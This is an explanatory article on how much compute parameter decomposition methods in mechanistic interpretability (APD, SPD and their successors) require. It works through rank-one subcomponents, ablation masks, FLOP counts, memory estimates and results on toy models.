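# The compute cost of decomposing neural network weights into components

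## What parameter decomposition does and how its compute is counted

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks. The methods split a trained network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers set by training) into many small parts and learn which parts matter for the output on each input. Researchers hope this will let a person study one part at a time, such as the part that holds a memorised phrase, when nobody can make sense of the whole network.

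Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the approach with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Stochastic (SPD), adversarial (VPD) and targeted (tPD) parameter decomposition followed. All of them learn the parts by running the network repeatedly with some parts switched off, and the compute this takes has limited them to small networks. The largest network that anyone has decomposed in full is a language model with four layers and 28 million weights, or 67 million including the table that turns words into vectors. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, estimate that decomposing frontier language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

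### Weights, passes and rank-one pieces

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, called its activations, by one or more weight matrices and applies a simple nonlinear function. The matrix multiplications account for most of the layer's computation. A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has its own list of activations at every layer, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

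A forward pass runs an input through all the layers, from first to last. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. It computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then completes the training step by adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In parameter decomposition, the network under study, called the target model, has already finished training and its weights stay frozen. Decomposition trains only the parts and any auxiliary network that predicts which parts matter.

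In most of these methods the parts are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is one that two vectors, U and V, determine completely: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of U times the j-th number of V. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 3). It is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

- piece A, with U = (1, 2) and V = (2, 1, 0), has rows (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0);
- piece B, with U = (0, 1) and V = (0, 0, 3), has rows (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

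Applying a rank-one piece to an input means taking the dot product of V with the input, which gives a single number, and multiplying U by that number. For the input (1, 1, 0), piece A gives 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6) and piece B gives zero. The full matrix W also gives (3, 6), so halving or deleting piece B would not change the output for this input. For the input (0, 0, 1), deleting piece A would not change the output.

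W can also be split in other ways. Making each column a separate piece gives three pieces, and the input (1, 1, 0) then uses two of them instead of only piece A. The pieces add up to W in both splits, so a method needs further criteria to choose between them.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call such a piece of a single weight matrix a subcomponent. Before training, the researcher allocates a number of subcomponent slots, C, to each matrix, and some end up unused. C can exceed the number of rows or columns because networks appear to fit more computations into a matrix than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A parameter component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the target model. APD learns parameter components directly, and each takes as much memory as the target model. A subcomponent also corresponds to a vector of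 that length, with zeros for every other matrix, so a group of subcomponents can add up to a parameter component.

### The aims of a decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists four aims for a decomposition. The parts should sum to the original weights. As few of them as possible should be necessary on any one input. Removing any combination of the unnecessary parts should leave the output unchanged. Each part should also be simple, since otherwise the entire network could be treated as a single part and meet the other three aims.

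The easiest requirement to guarantee is that the components sum exactly to the original weights. VPD and tPD do this by adding a delta component for each matrix, equal to the matrix minus all its subcomponents. Both methods then have to make sure that the delta component contains nothing important.

The aim of being able to remove unnecessary parts in any combination drives the compute. Researchers call this removal ablation, which means switching a part off, fully or partly, during a forward pass. A single check of the output with all the supposedly unnecessary parts switched off can miss parts that the network uses. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Switching off both leaves the output unchanged, but switching off only one shifts it, so the single check would wrongly pass both as unnecessary.

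Bushnaq and colleagues give a more damaging case in the 2026 paper. In it, a decomposition has one made-up part for each training input, which reproduces the right output on that input and is labelled unnecessary on all others. One leftover part is added so that the sum comes out right. This decomposition needs a single part per input and reconstructs every output perfectly, but it is a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the network. The combination test excludes it because leaving on some of the parts made for other inputs makes the output wrong. In a decomposition that passes, the parts that explain one input and the parts that explain another can run together and still give roughly the right output on both, so explanations of single inputs can add up to an account of the whole network.

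How strictly to apply the test is an open question, and it affects compute because a stricter test takes more passes. Unused parts each add a little interference, and a thorough enough search can find a combination in which all this interference points in the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues would not want to reject a decomposition for that alone, but they admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be.

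In practice the test works through masks. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g for each input, a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how far one can ablate it without changing the output. In a given forward pass the method multiplies the subcomponent by a mask m, where

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

If g is 1, the mask must be 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on, but if g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. From SPD onwards, an auxiliary network called the causal importance network predicts g and is trained alongside the subcomponents. The reconstruction loss is the difference between the outputs of the masked model and the target model. For language models, this is usually a KL divergence, which measures how far one predicted probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

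### Why nobody can check every combination

If each of C parts can be either on or off, there are 2^C combinations, and each combination needs its own forward pass for every input. With C = 100, that is about 1.27 × 10^30 passes per input. At a billion passes per second, one input would take about 40 trillion years.

Real cases are far worse. The 67-million-parameter model has 38,912 subcomponent slots, and VPD sets the masks separately at every token position, so a text of 512 tokens involves almost 20 million masks in a single forward pass. Knowing the causal importances would barely help, because on average only 205 subcomponents have a non-zero importance at a given position. Nearly all the masks would still be free to vary. The method also has to learn the importances from the ablations.

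With partial ablation, a full check is impossible even in theory, because a mask can take any value in an interval and there are infinitely many combinations. Every method therefore samples or approximates. Braun and colleagues judged that the exact calculation would take too much compute, so they estimated each component's importance from gradients. SPD draws masks at random, and one draw per training step was sufficient on its toy models. VPD also searches for the masks that do the most damage, because random draws can miss bad combinations, and tPD keeps that search. Each set of masks requires a full forward pass, and also a backward pass if the result is used for learning.

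Methods that decompose activations can avoid this. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to reconstruct one layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. A researcher can run the target model once, store that layer's activations and train on the stored copies, because the loss only compares each stored vector with its reconstruction. Parameter decomposition in the form described here defines importance by the effect on the final output, so each ablation has to be run through all the later layers. Stored activations cannot replace these passes, because a mask on an early matrix changes the activations that reach every matrix after it. Only the target model's own activations and outputs stay the same from one pass to the next.

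Activation methods may not take less compute overall. Braun and colleagues granted that decomposing one layer's activations may take relatively little compute. But fully describing a network would require a dictionary of directions for every layer, and then the connections between the dictionaries. They suspected that a reasonably efficient parameter method would compare well with the total compute for all of this. This was a conjecture about future methods, since APD itself took too much compute to use on anything beyond toy models.

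### Counting the operations

The unit of compute here is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. The counting rule comes from an appendix in which Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate the compute used in their own runs and the VPD run.

Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × k matrix takes about 2mnk FLOPs, because the result has m × k entries and each takes n multiplications and about n additions. For one weight matrix and one token, the number of FLOPs is therefore about twice the number of weights. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the AI research institute Epoch AI, gives the same figure for many common layers.

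A backward pass counts as twice the compute of the corresponding forward pass because it computes two gradients at each matrix, one for the weights and one for the incoming activations (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026). Each gradient takes about as much work as the forward multiplication. The forward and backward passes together therefore take about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, which is the figure the research group EleutherAI gives for training a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

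The factor of two is an approximation. Epoch AI puts the ratio at one to one for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to send gradients to. The factor is also too high when a search for damaging masks adjusts only the masks. Such a step does not need the gradients of U and V, and without them the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Vigouroux and Sharkey apply the full factor to these steps, so their totals probably overstate the compute used.

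Applying a decomposed matrix takes 2C(d_in + d_out) FLOPs per token, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of its input and output vectors. Taking the dot product of the input with all C of the V vectors takes 2C × d_in FLOPs, and adding up the C scaled U vectors takes 2C × d_out. The masks add only C multiplications, which is negligible.

For example, one matrix in the 67-million-parameter model turns 768 numbers into 3,072. VPD used 3,072 slots for it. The middle row below shows 768 slots for comparison, the minimum needed to reproduce a full-rank matrix of this shape.

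| 768 × 3,072 matrix | Numbers stored | Forward FLOPs per token | Forward plus backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.36 million | 4.72 million | 14.2 million |
| Decomposed, C = 768 | 2.95 million | 5.90 million | 17.7 million |
| Decomposed, C = 3,072 | 11.80 million | 23.59 million | 70.8 million |

With VPD's allocation, one masked pass through this matrix takes exactly five times as much compute as a pass through the original, and there are five times as many parameters to train. The decomposed and original forms have equal compute and parameter counts at about 614 slots. A decomposition can't use fewer slots than that if it must reproduce all of a full-rank matrix, but it can if it only has to explain part of what the matrix does.

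The formula omits the delta component. Applying it as a separate matrix would add at least 4.72 million FLOPs per forward pass in this example, or 20% of the 3,072-slot figure. The formula also omits softmax, normalisation and activation functions, though these are small. Vigouroux and Sharkey add 4 × sequence length × d_model FLOPs per token per layer for attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Here d_model is the width of the model (768 in this example). The final conversion into next-token scores adds 2 × d_model × vocabulary size FLOPs per token. Every masked pass includes both computations, even though the methods do not decompose them.

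Three quantities determine how much compute a run uses, and I give them for each case below as far as the published details allow. One is the number of passes per step. In the targeted method, for example, a step includes one forward pass through the frozen target model, a forward and a backward pass through the causal importance network, and a forward and a backward pass through the masked model for each reconstruction loss, plus the search for damaging masks.

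Compute also depends on how many parameters are trained in the subcomponents (or, in APD, the full components) and the causal importance network. Training more parameters takes more FLOPs per pass and more memory, because the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter. Finally, compute depends on the number of training steps, though tokens are a better measure because the amount of data in a step depends on the batch size. For example, a VPD step on 64 sequences of 512 tokens covers 32,768 tokens.

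## Attribution-based decomposition of toy models

Braun and colleagues designed APD mainly to determine what a network's mechanisms are, and put this ahead of efficiency. Each of APD's C parameter components is as large as the target model, which has N weights, so that a single component can cover a whole mechanism, even one spread over several layers. Training starts from random components and adjusts them with three losses.

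### One training step

A step begins with a forward pass of the target model on a batch of inputs. A backward pass then starts from a single output, o, and computes the gradient of that output with respect to every weight. The dot product of this gradient with component c is

e(o, c) = Σ_i (∂f_o / ∂θ_i) × P_c,i

where f_o is the output, θ_i is the i-th weight and P_c,i is the i-th number in the component. It estimates how far output o would move if one subtracted the component from the weights. APD needs this estimate for every output, so it runs one backward pass per output. It then combines the estimates for all d outputs into one attribution per component:

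A_c = √( (1/d) × Σ_o e(o, c)² )

For example, a component that would move one of two outputs by 3 and the other by −4 gets an attribution of √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5.

APD then selects components by keeping the highest attributions across the whole batch. The researcher sets k, the average number of components kept per input. With k = 1.28 and a batch of 2,048 inputs, APD keeps 2,621 component-input pairs, so some inputs have more components than others.

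The components kept for an input x add up to a new set of weights, κ(x). APD runs a second forward pass with these weights and compares the result with the target model's output:

L_minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)))

Here θ* is the target model's weights and D is a distance such as mean squared error. A backward pass from this loss adjusts the kept components so that they better reproduce the output on their own. For the two largest toy models, Braun and colleagues also compared activations inside the network, because the components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

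The second pass tests only one combination, with the kept components on and all the others off. APD never samples the other combinations during training, so it relies on the attributions to identify components that could be removed in any combination.

The remaining two losses need no passes through the network. The faithfulness loss adds up the squared gaps between the target weights and the sum of the components:

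L_faithfulness = Σ_i (θ*_i − Σ_c P_c,i)²

The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the kept components. Braun and colleagues derive it from the number of bits needed to describe what the network did on one input. Naming an active component takes log₂ C bits, and each rank-one piece inside it takes a further α bits. Two rank-one pieces that always act together therefore take fewer bits to describe as one component, because they need only one name. Pieces that often act separately can take fewer bits as two components. If α were zero, the shortest description would be a single component containing the entire network, and if α were very large, every component would have rank one.

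Rank is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient for training. APD instead penalises a smooth substitute, the Schatten norm. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and its singular values λ are the sizes of those pieces. The loss sums λ^p over all the matrices in the kept components, with p set to 0.9 or 1 in the experiments. At p = 0.9, one piece of size 4 adds about 3.5 to the loss and four pieces of size 1 add 4, so training favours fewer pieces.

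Calculating singular values for every component at every step would be slow. For a 1,000 × 50 matrix, like those in the toy models, it takes a small multiple of 2.5 million operations. Braun and colleagues avoid this by storing each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces from the start. They replace each singular value with the product of the lengths of the piece's U and V vectors, which takes about 0.1 million operations for all 50 pieces. The two quantities are equal only if the pieces are at right angles to each other, but minimising the loss pushes them towards that arrangement.

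The total loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β × L_minimality + α × L_simplicity

and the researcher has to choose α and β.

### Three toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The first was Anthropic's toy model of superposition, a standard test case that is trained to compress a list of numbers, called features, into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two hidden dimensions, its weight matrix has two rows and five columns. Each feature is active only 5% of the time, and reconstructing an input with one active feature requires only that feature's column. The expected mechanisms are therefore the five columns. A standard factorisation such as the singular value decomposition cannot find them, because it gives at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is two.

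APD recovered the columns in this network and in a larger one with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means they point in the same direction. However, the components were only 89% and 94% as long as the columns. Braun and colleagues suspect this shrinkage comes from a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses.

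The second network performs a task called compressed computation. It has 100 inputs and learned to compute x + ReLU(x) for each input x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has only 50 neurons for these 100 functions, so each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. APD started with 130 components because some "die" during training, after which no input activates them. It found a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used the same neurons as the target model, again with some shrinkage.

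After training, Braun and colleagues ran a version of the combination test on this network by switching off random halves of the components. The output usually changed little if the component for the active input stayed on, but the error rose sharply if that component was switched off. The separation was imperfect because some components also helped compute a second function, and switching them off caused large errors whenever that function was needed.

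The third network computes the same 100 functions but has its 50 neurons split over two layers. APD's components were made so large so that they could span layers, and in this network it found components that span both. More components served two functions than in the one-layer network.

| Target model | Weights decomposed | Components | Components × weights | Training steps | Backward passes per input for attributions |
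|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 40 features | 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Compressed computation | 100,000 | 130 | 13 million | 40,000 | 100 |
| Cross-layer | 100,000 | 200 | 20 million | 10,000 | 100 |

In the 2025 paper that introduced SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that APD had split half of the compressed-computation weights incorrectly. APD had divided the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input, but they found that this matrix acts as a single block of rank 50. They attributed the error to a poor choice of k. Three of APD's inventors wrote the SPD paper, so they were correcting their own earlier claim.

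The toy models also covered a narrow range of mechanisms. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2025) worried that the experiments tested whether APD could find stored features more than whether it could find steps in a computation. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's inventors, agreed that the concern was reasonable and suggested giving the superposition model a middle matrix that every input has to use in full. Bushnaq and colleagues built such a model, using an identity matrix, and report that APD failed to find its mechanisms.

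### Gradient attribution as a shortcut

Measuring a component's effect directly means removing it and running the network again, which takes one forward pass per component for every input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the same problem for activation patching, which measures the effect of a model's internal parts by replacing their activations. A full sweep of the largest models can take millions to billions of forward passes. They propose estimating the effects from gradients as a first filter before direct measurement, which takes only a small, fixed number of passes for the estimates.

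APD gets only part of this reduction in compute because it estimates how each component affects every output, while a single backward pass covers only one number, such as the loss. It uses these estimates to choose components without first measuring each component's effect directly.

The estimates can be badly wrong because they assume that the gradient, which is the slope at the current weights, stays the same until the component is gone. This assumption is known to fail for attention. Suppose a model divides its attention between two positions with scores of 10 and 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares, gives the first position 99.995% of the attention. The slope there is close to zero, so the estimated drop in that share from reducing the score from 10 to 0 is only about 0.05 percentage points. The share would actually fall to 50%, a change about 1,100 times as large.

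Kramár and colleagues found two classes of failure that produce false negatives, where parts that matter get low attributions. In APD, a component with a wrongly low attribution can be left out of the second pass, and the minimality loss then does not train it on that input. Braun and colleagues also wrote a small network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. Sharkey told Filan that the network looked simple but worked badly with gradient attributions, and the researchers eventually moved it to an appendix.

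Braun and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points as a component goes from absent to fully present. This should be more accurate when the gradient changes along the way, but ten points would require ten times as many backward passes. The other is to learn a mask for each component on each input, which would avoid the gradient estimate.

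### Component size and the number of outputs

An APD step takes two forward passes, one backward pass per output to compute attributions, and one more backward pass. Sharkey described it to Filan as two forward and two backward passes, which counts all the attribution passes as one. By the counting rule in the previous section, a forward pass through the compressed-computation network takes about 0.6 million FLOPs per input, including the fixed matrices at either end. The 100 backward passes for attributions take about 120 million FLOPs per input. Over 40,000 steps of 2,048 inputs, the attribution passes take roughly 10^16 FLOPs, and the other passes add about 2%.

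A language model has far more weights and outputs. Take the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed with VPD, which has 28 million weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and suppose that APD used 10,000 components. The components would contain

28 million × 10,000 = 2.8 × 10^11 numbers.

At four bytes per number, the components would take up about 1.1 TB, compared with 112 MB for the original weights. The optimiser's two running averages per number would raise the total to about 3.4 TB, before counting gradients and activations. Storing full-rank matrices as sums of rank-one pieces would take more memory, up to twice as much for square matrices.

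The figure of 10,000 components is illustrative. Sharkey expects APD to need perhaps twice as many components as there are mechanisms, but nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model has. Braun and colleagues think this number cannot exceed the number of weights, N. If it grew in proportion to N, storage would grow as N², which they consider the very worst case and Sharkey called a pessimistic upper bound. With one component per weight, this model would need about 7.8 × 10^14 numbers, or more than 3,000 TB.

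Compute would be just as large an obstacle. The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so APD would need some 50,000 backward passes for each position in a text. Each pass takes about 112 million FLOPs, even counting only the decomposed weights at that one position. The total is 5.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per position, about 33,000 times what ordinary training takes. A text of 512 tokens would need about 26 million backward passes.

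The dot products between gradients and components add to this compute. Even if the implementation shares work between outputs, it has to apply every component to the activations once. For a full-rank component, this takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so 10,000 components would add the equivalent of about 10,000 forward passes per position.

### Proposals for cutting the cost

Braun and colleagues expected later versions to need much less memory. Theories of computation in superposition suggest that a network can hold many mechanisms without interference only if each has low rank or occupies few layers. If so, most of the numbers in a full-size component are unnecessary. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the full matrix takes 2.36 million. Higher-rank mechanisms could be assembled afterwards from several such pieces.

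They also suggested decomposing one layer at a time, so that the components for the whole network do not all have to be in memory at once. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the inventors then worked, announced the method in a post, *attribution based parameter decomposition*. In it, Apollo expected components to need further restrictions before the method could work on large models, and noted that different components might have to be active at different token positions. It expected to begin its work on large language models by decomposing one layer. A decomposition of one layer cannot by itself show a mechanism that spans several, so working on single layers gives up some of APD's original appeal.

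For the backward passes, Braun and colleagues point in a footnote to random sources, a technique from simulations in particle physics. In a common form of it, one gives each output a random sign s_o, either +1 or −1, and runs a single backward pass from the signed sum of all the outputs. The dot product with component c is then

Σ_o s_o × e(o, c).

Squaring this gives the sum of the e(o, c)² terms in the attribution formula, plus cross terms between different outputs. The cross terms average to zero over many draws of the signs, so one backward pass gives an unbiased estimate of the sum.

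A single draw is very noisy. If many outputs contribute about equally, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the quantity being estimated, which could easily change which components make the top k. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 draws. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this would still require 250 times fewer backward passes than the exact calculation. Braun and colleagues mention the technique only as a future possibility and report no test of it. It would not reduce the size of the components or correct the errors of gradient attribution.

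They also argue that parameter decomposition might be worth using even if it took more compute than activation-based methods, because it offers a way to find minimal circuits in superposition. That argument would be stronger if APD worked reliably beyond toy models.

### Repeated runs

APD often needed extensive tuning before it found the right answer, so using it takes more compute than a single run. Braun and colleagues report that the weights on the losses mattered a great deal and k somewhat less, while learning-rate schedules, the number of steps and the batch size made little difference. Across their experiments, α ranged from 0.7 to 20 and β from 1 to 10. Trying just five values each for α, β and k would take 125 full runs.

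Tuning was difficult, partly because both low and high values of k caused errors. Inputs to the compressed-computation network have one active feature on average. With k = 1, which matches this average, some batches contain more active features than APD can keep components, which favors putting two functions into one component. Raising k to 1.28 avoids most of this, but on many batches APD then keeps more components than it needs and spreads a single function over several of them. Apollo Research suspected that top-k caused much of the mixing between mechanisms, and considered APD too sensitive to apply to large language models.

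Sharkey explained to Filan that, on toy models, the researchers could search for a k that gave the mechanisms they expected. They cannot do this for a language model, because its mechanisms are not known in advance. Even on toy models, the expected mechanisms can be wrong, as the later correction to the compressed-computation result suggests.

Braun and colleagues saw fewer of these problems in their larger toy models and hoped that they might fade with scale. The evidence is mixed, since Bushnaq and colleagues later reported that APD struggled with more than two layers because it was sensitive to these settings. A variation on the two-layer experiment was more promising. Braun and colleagues forced each component to have rank one in every layer, so that no component could hold two complete functions. The spreading of functions over several components then almost disappeared, even with k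 left at 1.28.

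## Stochastic decomposition of toy models

SPD replaced APD's full-size components, gradient attributions and choice of k, the three parts that caused the most trouble. It trains directly for the combination test by running the network with random ablations and penalising any change in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues at first used an early version of this loss only to check decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's inventors, suggested training on it.

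### One training step

Before training, the researcher creates C subcomponents for each weight matrix, with random U and V vectors. Each subcomponent also gets its own very small causal importance network.

A training step begins with a forward pass of the target model on a batch of inputs. SPD keeps the outputs and the activations a that enter each matrix. The dot product of a with a subcomponent's V vector gives one number, h, called the inner activation. The causal importance network passes h through one hidden layer (16 neurons in most of the experiments) and clips the result to between 0 and 1 to give the causal importance g. A value stuck at 0 or 1 would have no gradient and could never recover, so SPD leaves a slope of 0.01 in the clipped regions.

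SPD then draws the r in the mask formula, m = g + (1 − g) × r, at random for every subcomponent on every input, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. It replaces each weight matrix W with the masked sum

W′ = Σ_c m_c × U_c V_cᵀ

and the network runs again with these weights. The stochastic reconstruction loss averages the resulting error over S draws:

L_stochastic = (1/S) × Σ_s D(f(x, W′_s), f(x, W))

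Here D is mean squared error or KL divergence, depending on the type of output.

In this example, a matrix has three subcomponents, whose causal importances on one input are 1, 0.4 and 0. The last column shows what each subcomponent adds to the matrix's output when fully on.

| Subcomponent | g | First r | First mask | Second r | Second mask | Contribution when fully on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
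| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | (3, 6) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.46 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 2) |

With all components on, the matrix outputs (4, 8). The first draw gives (3.7, 6.4) and the second gives (3.46, 7.6). If the later layers turn all three into the same final output, the loss is zero and the causal importances were high enough. Otherwise, the backward pass raises some of the causal importances, changes the U and V vectors, or both.

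The gradient reaches g through the mask formula. Raising g by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.1 × (1 − r), which is 0.08 when r is 0.2 and 0.02 when r is 0.8. So draws in which the subcomponent was mostly off change g the most.

With this loss alone, the causal importance networks could output 1 for everything, and nothing would ever be ablated. A second loss, the importance minimality loss, pushes them down:

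L_importance = Σ |g|^p, summed over all subcomponents in all matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1 or p = 2. In a sparse autoencoder, p = 2 would be a poor choice because splitting one active feature into many weaker ones would lower the penalty. In SPD, splitting a needed subcomponent in two raises the penalty because both halves are still needed and each has a causal importance near 1.

The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, divided by the number of weights. A layer-wise version of the reconstruction loss completes the set, and the total is

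L = L_faithfulness + β₁ × L_stochastic + β₂ × L_layerwise + β₃ × L_importance

SPD has no simplicity loss, because a rank-one piece of a single matrix is already about as simple as a piece can be.

### Why random masks can train for every mask

SPD aims for zero reconstruction loss under every permitted mask. There are infinitely many such masks, but the loss is never negative and changes continuously with the masks, so its average over them can be zero only if it is zero for every one. A random draw of masks gives an unbiased estimate of this average, so a gradient step on fresh draws lowers it in expectation. Ordinary training on small random batches of data relies on the same argument.

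SPD's run on the compressed-computation network had 30,000 steps of 2,048 inputs each. With one draw per input, it sampled about 61 million sets of masks. All of them trained the same U and V vectors, so a correction made for one set of masks usually helped with similar ones.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of an incorrect decomposition that random masks prevent. Suppose a network contains a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The correct decomposition has two rank-one pieces, and most inputs need both. The incorrect one has many pieces pointing in different directions around a circle, and the causal importance networks switch on only the piece that lines up with the input. The minimality loss is lower because one piece is active instead of two. Extra pieces, labelled unimportant on every input,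 are added so that all the pieces sum to the original matrix.

This scheme fails because SPD masks unimportant subcomponents by random amounts instead of always ablating them completely. For the input (1, 0), the subcomponent pointing along (1, 0) gives the correct output, but one at 45 degrees adds (0.5, 0.5) when fully on. A random mask of 0.6 on that second subcomponent adds (0.3, 0.3), which changes the output to (1.3, 0.3), and the filler subcomponents add further errors. Training can remove these errors only by giving up the scheme. Training against such errors also shrinks unused subcomponents to almost nothing, so a researcher can allocate more of them than the matrix needs.

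Random masks also reveal two parts that cancel each other out. Two independent masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so in most draws the parts no longer fully cancel.

They are much worse at finding bad combinations that involve many subcomponents, because in practice the average loss gets small without ever reaching zero. A small average leaves room for large errors at rare masks. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by a small amount δ when fully on, half of them upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. Under random masks the total shift has a standard deviation of

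δ × √(100/12) ≈ 2.9δ.

The worst masks keep the 50 upward shifts and remove the 50 downward ones, for a total shift of 50δ. That is about 17 standard deviations, so no realistic number of random draws would come near it. For n such subcomponents, the worst case is √(3n) standard deviations, or about 173 when n is 10,000. Random sampling is therefore less able to find the worst case as the decomposition grows, and VPD later added a search for damaging masks to address this.

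### Storage

Rank-one subcomponents take far less memory than full matrices. For one weight matrix, C full-size pieces contain C × d_in × d_out numbers, while C rank-one pieces contain C × (d_in + d_out). For a 768 × 3,072 matrix with C = 3,072, the two figures are

- full-size: 3,072 × 768 × 3,072 ≈ 7.2 billion numbers, or 29 GB at four bytes each;
- rank-one: 3,072 × (768 + 3,072) ≈ 11.8 million numbers, or 47 MB.

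Adam's running averages triple the memory needed for both versions. The rank-one version is 614 times smaller for any C, and this factor grows with the width of the network, reaching about 2,460 for a matrix four times as large in each dimension.

This comparison assumes both methods use the same number of pieces. A mechanism of rank 10 takes one full-size component but ten subcomponents, so if the average mechanism had rank 10, the saving would fall to a factor of about 61. Someone also has to work out afterwards which subcomponents belong together. The grouping was obvious in the toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues left a general method for later work.

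The causal importance networks add little compute. One with 16 hidden neurons has 49 parameters, compared with 3,840 for a subcomponent of the matrix above. Each takes only its own subcomponent's inner activation as input. This keeps compute low but makes the estimate crude, because the input doesn't show whether a later layer will cancel the subcomponent's effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expected larger models to need more expressive causal importance networks, so this part of the saving may disappear at scale.

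### Passes per step

SPD doesn't need the backward passes that APD uses to compute attributions. Its loss is a single number, so one backward pass through a masked run gives the gradients for all the U and V vectors and causal importance networks.

The layer-wise loss then puts some of the passes back. A pass in which every subcomponent has a random mask gives a noisy training signal, since errors from all the matrices mix together. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also mask one matrix at a time, leave the others intact, and compare the final outputs:

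L_layerwise = (1/(L × S)) × Σ_l Σ_s D(f(x, only matrix l masked), f(x, W))

where L is the number of weight matrices. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, masking one matrix is the same as drawing r = 1 everywhere else. The masks in this loss are then already among those that the main loss covers, so adding it should not substantially change the best solution.

With S draws per step, the count is

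- forward passes: 1 + S × (1 + L);
- backward passes: S × (1 + L).

The compressed-computation network has two decomposed matrices, one leading into the neurons and one leading out. With S = 1, a step takes four forward and three backward passes, compared with two forward and 101 backward passes in APD. A transformer with 24 decomposed matrices would take 26 forward and 25 backward passes with S = 1, and 101 forward and 100 backward passes with S = 4.

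Nearly all the passes in the transformer come from the layer-wise loss. Without it, a step with S = 1 would take two forward passes and one backward pass. If a masked pass took as much compute as an ordinary one, and a backward pass took twice as much as a forward pass, the layer-wise loss would multiply the compute per step by 19. Doubling the number of layers quadruples the compute for the layer-wise passes, because it doubles both their number and the length of each.

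The compute needed for a layer-wise pass depends on which weights the unmasked matrices use, and the SPD paper is inconsistent about this. Its formula uses the target model's original weights, while its pseudocode uses the sum of each matrix's subcomponents. With the original weights, the activations before the masked matrix are the same as in the target model, so the forward pass could start at that matrix from stored activations and the backward pass could stop there. This would save about half the compute on average, and more if the decomposed matrices are slower to apply than the originals. With the summed subcomponents, every matrix runs in its decomposed form and receives gradients. Both versions keep the factor of L. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applied SPD to part of the language model GPT-2, avoids this factor with a loss that masks a subset of the matrices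 in each pass.

Drawing more masks per step is less urgent, since one draw was enough on the toy models. Ten steps with one draw each cover as many masks as one step with ten draws, but update the weights ten times instead of once.

### Recovery of known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the toy models from the APD paper and on harder versions of them. They first tested the superposition model, in which each column of the weight matrix should become one subcomponent. They trained for 40,000 steps, twice as many as in the APD run on the 40-feature network, with batches of 4,096 inputs. The table compares the recovered columns with the true ones, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long.

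| Network | Cosine similarity, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | not recovered | 1.000 | not recovered | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | not recovered | 1.000 | not recovered | 1.031 |

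In the first two rows, SPD improves on APD mainly in length, coming within about 1% of the true columns. APD's simplicity loss penalised the size of the pieces, which worked against the requirement that they sum to the original weights. SPD penalises only the causal importances. These can shrink too, but this has little effect because a causal importance of 0.95 instead of the correct 1 permits ablating the subcomponent by at most 5%.

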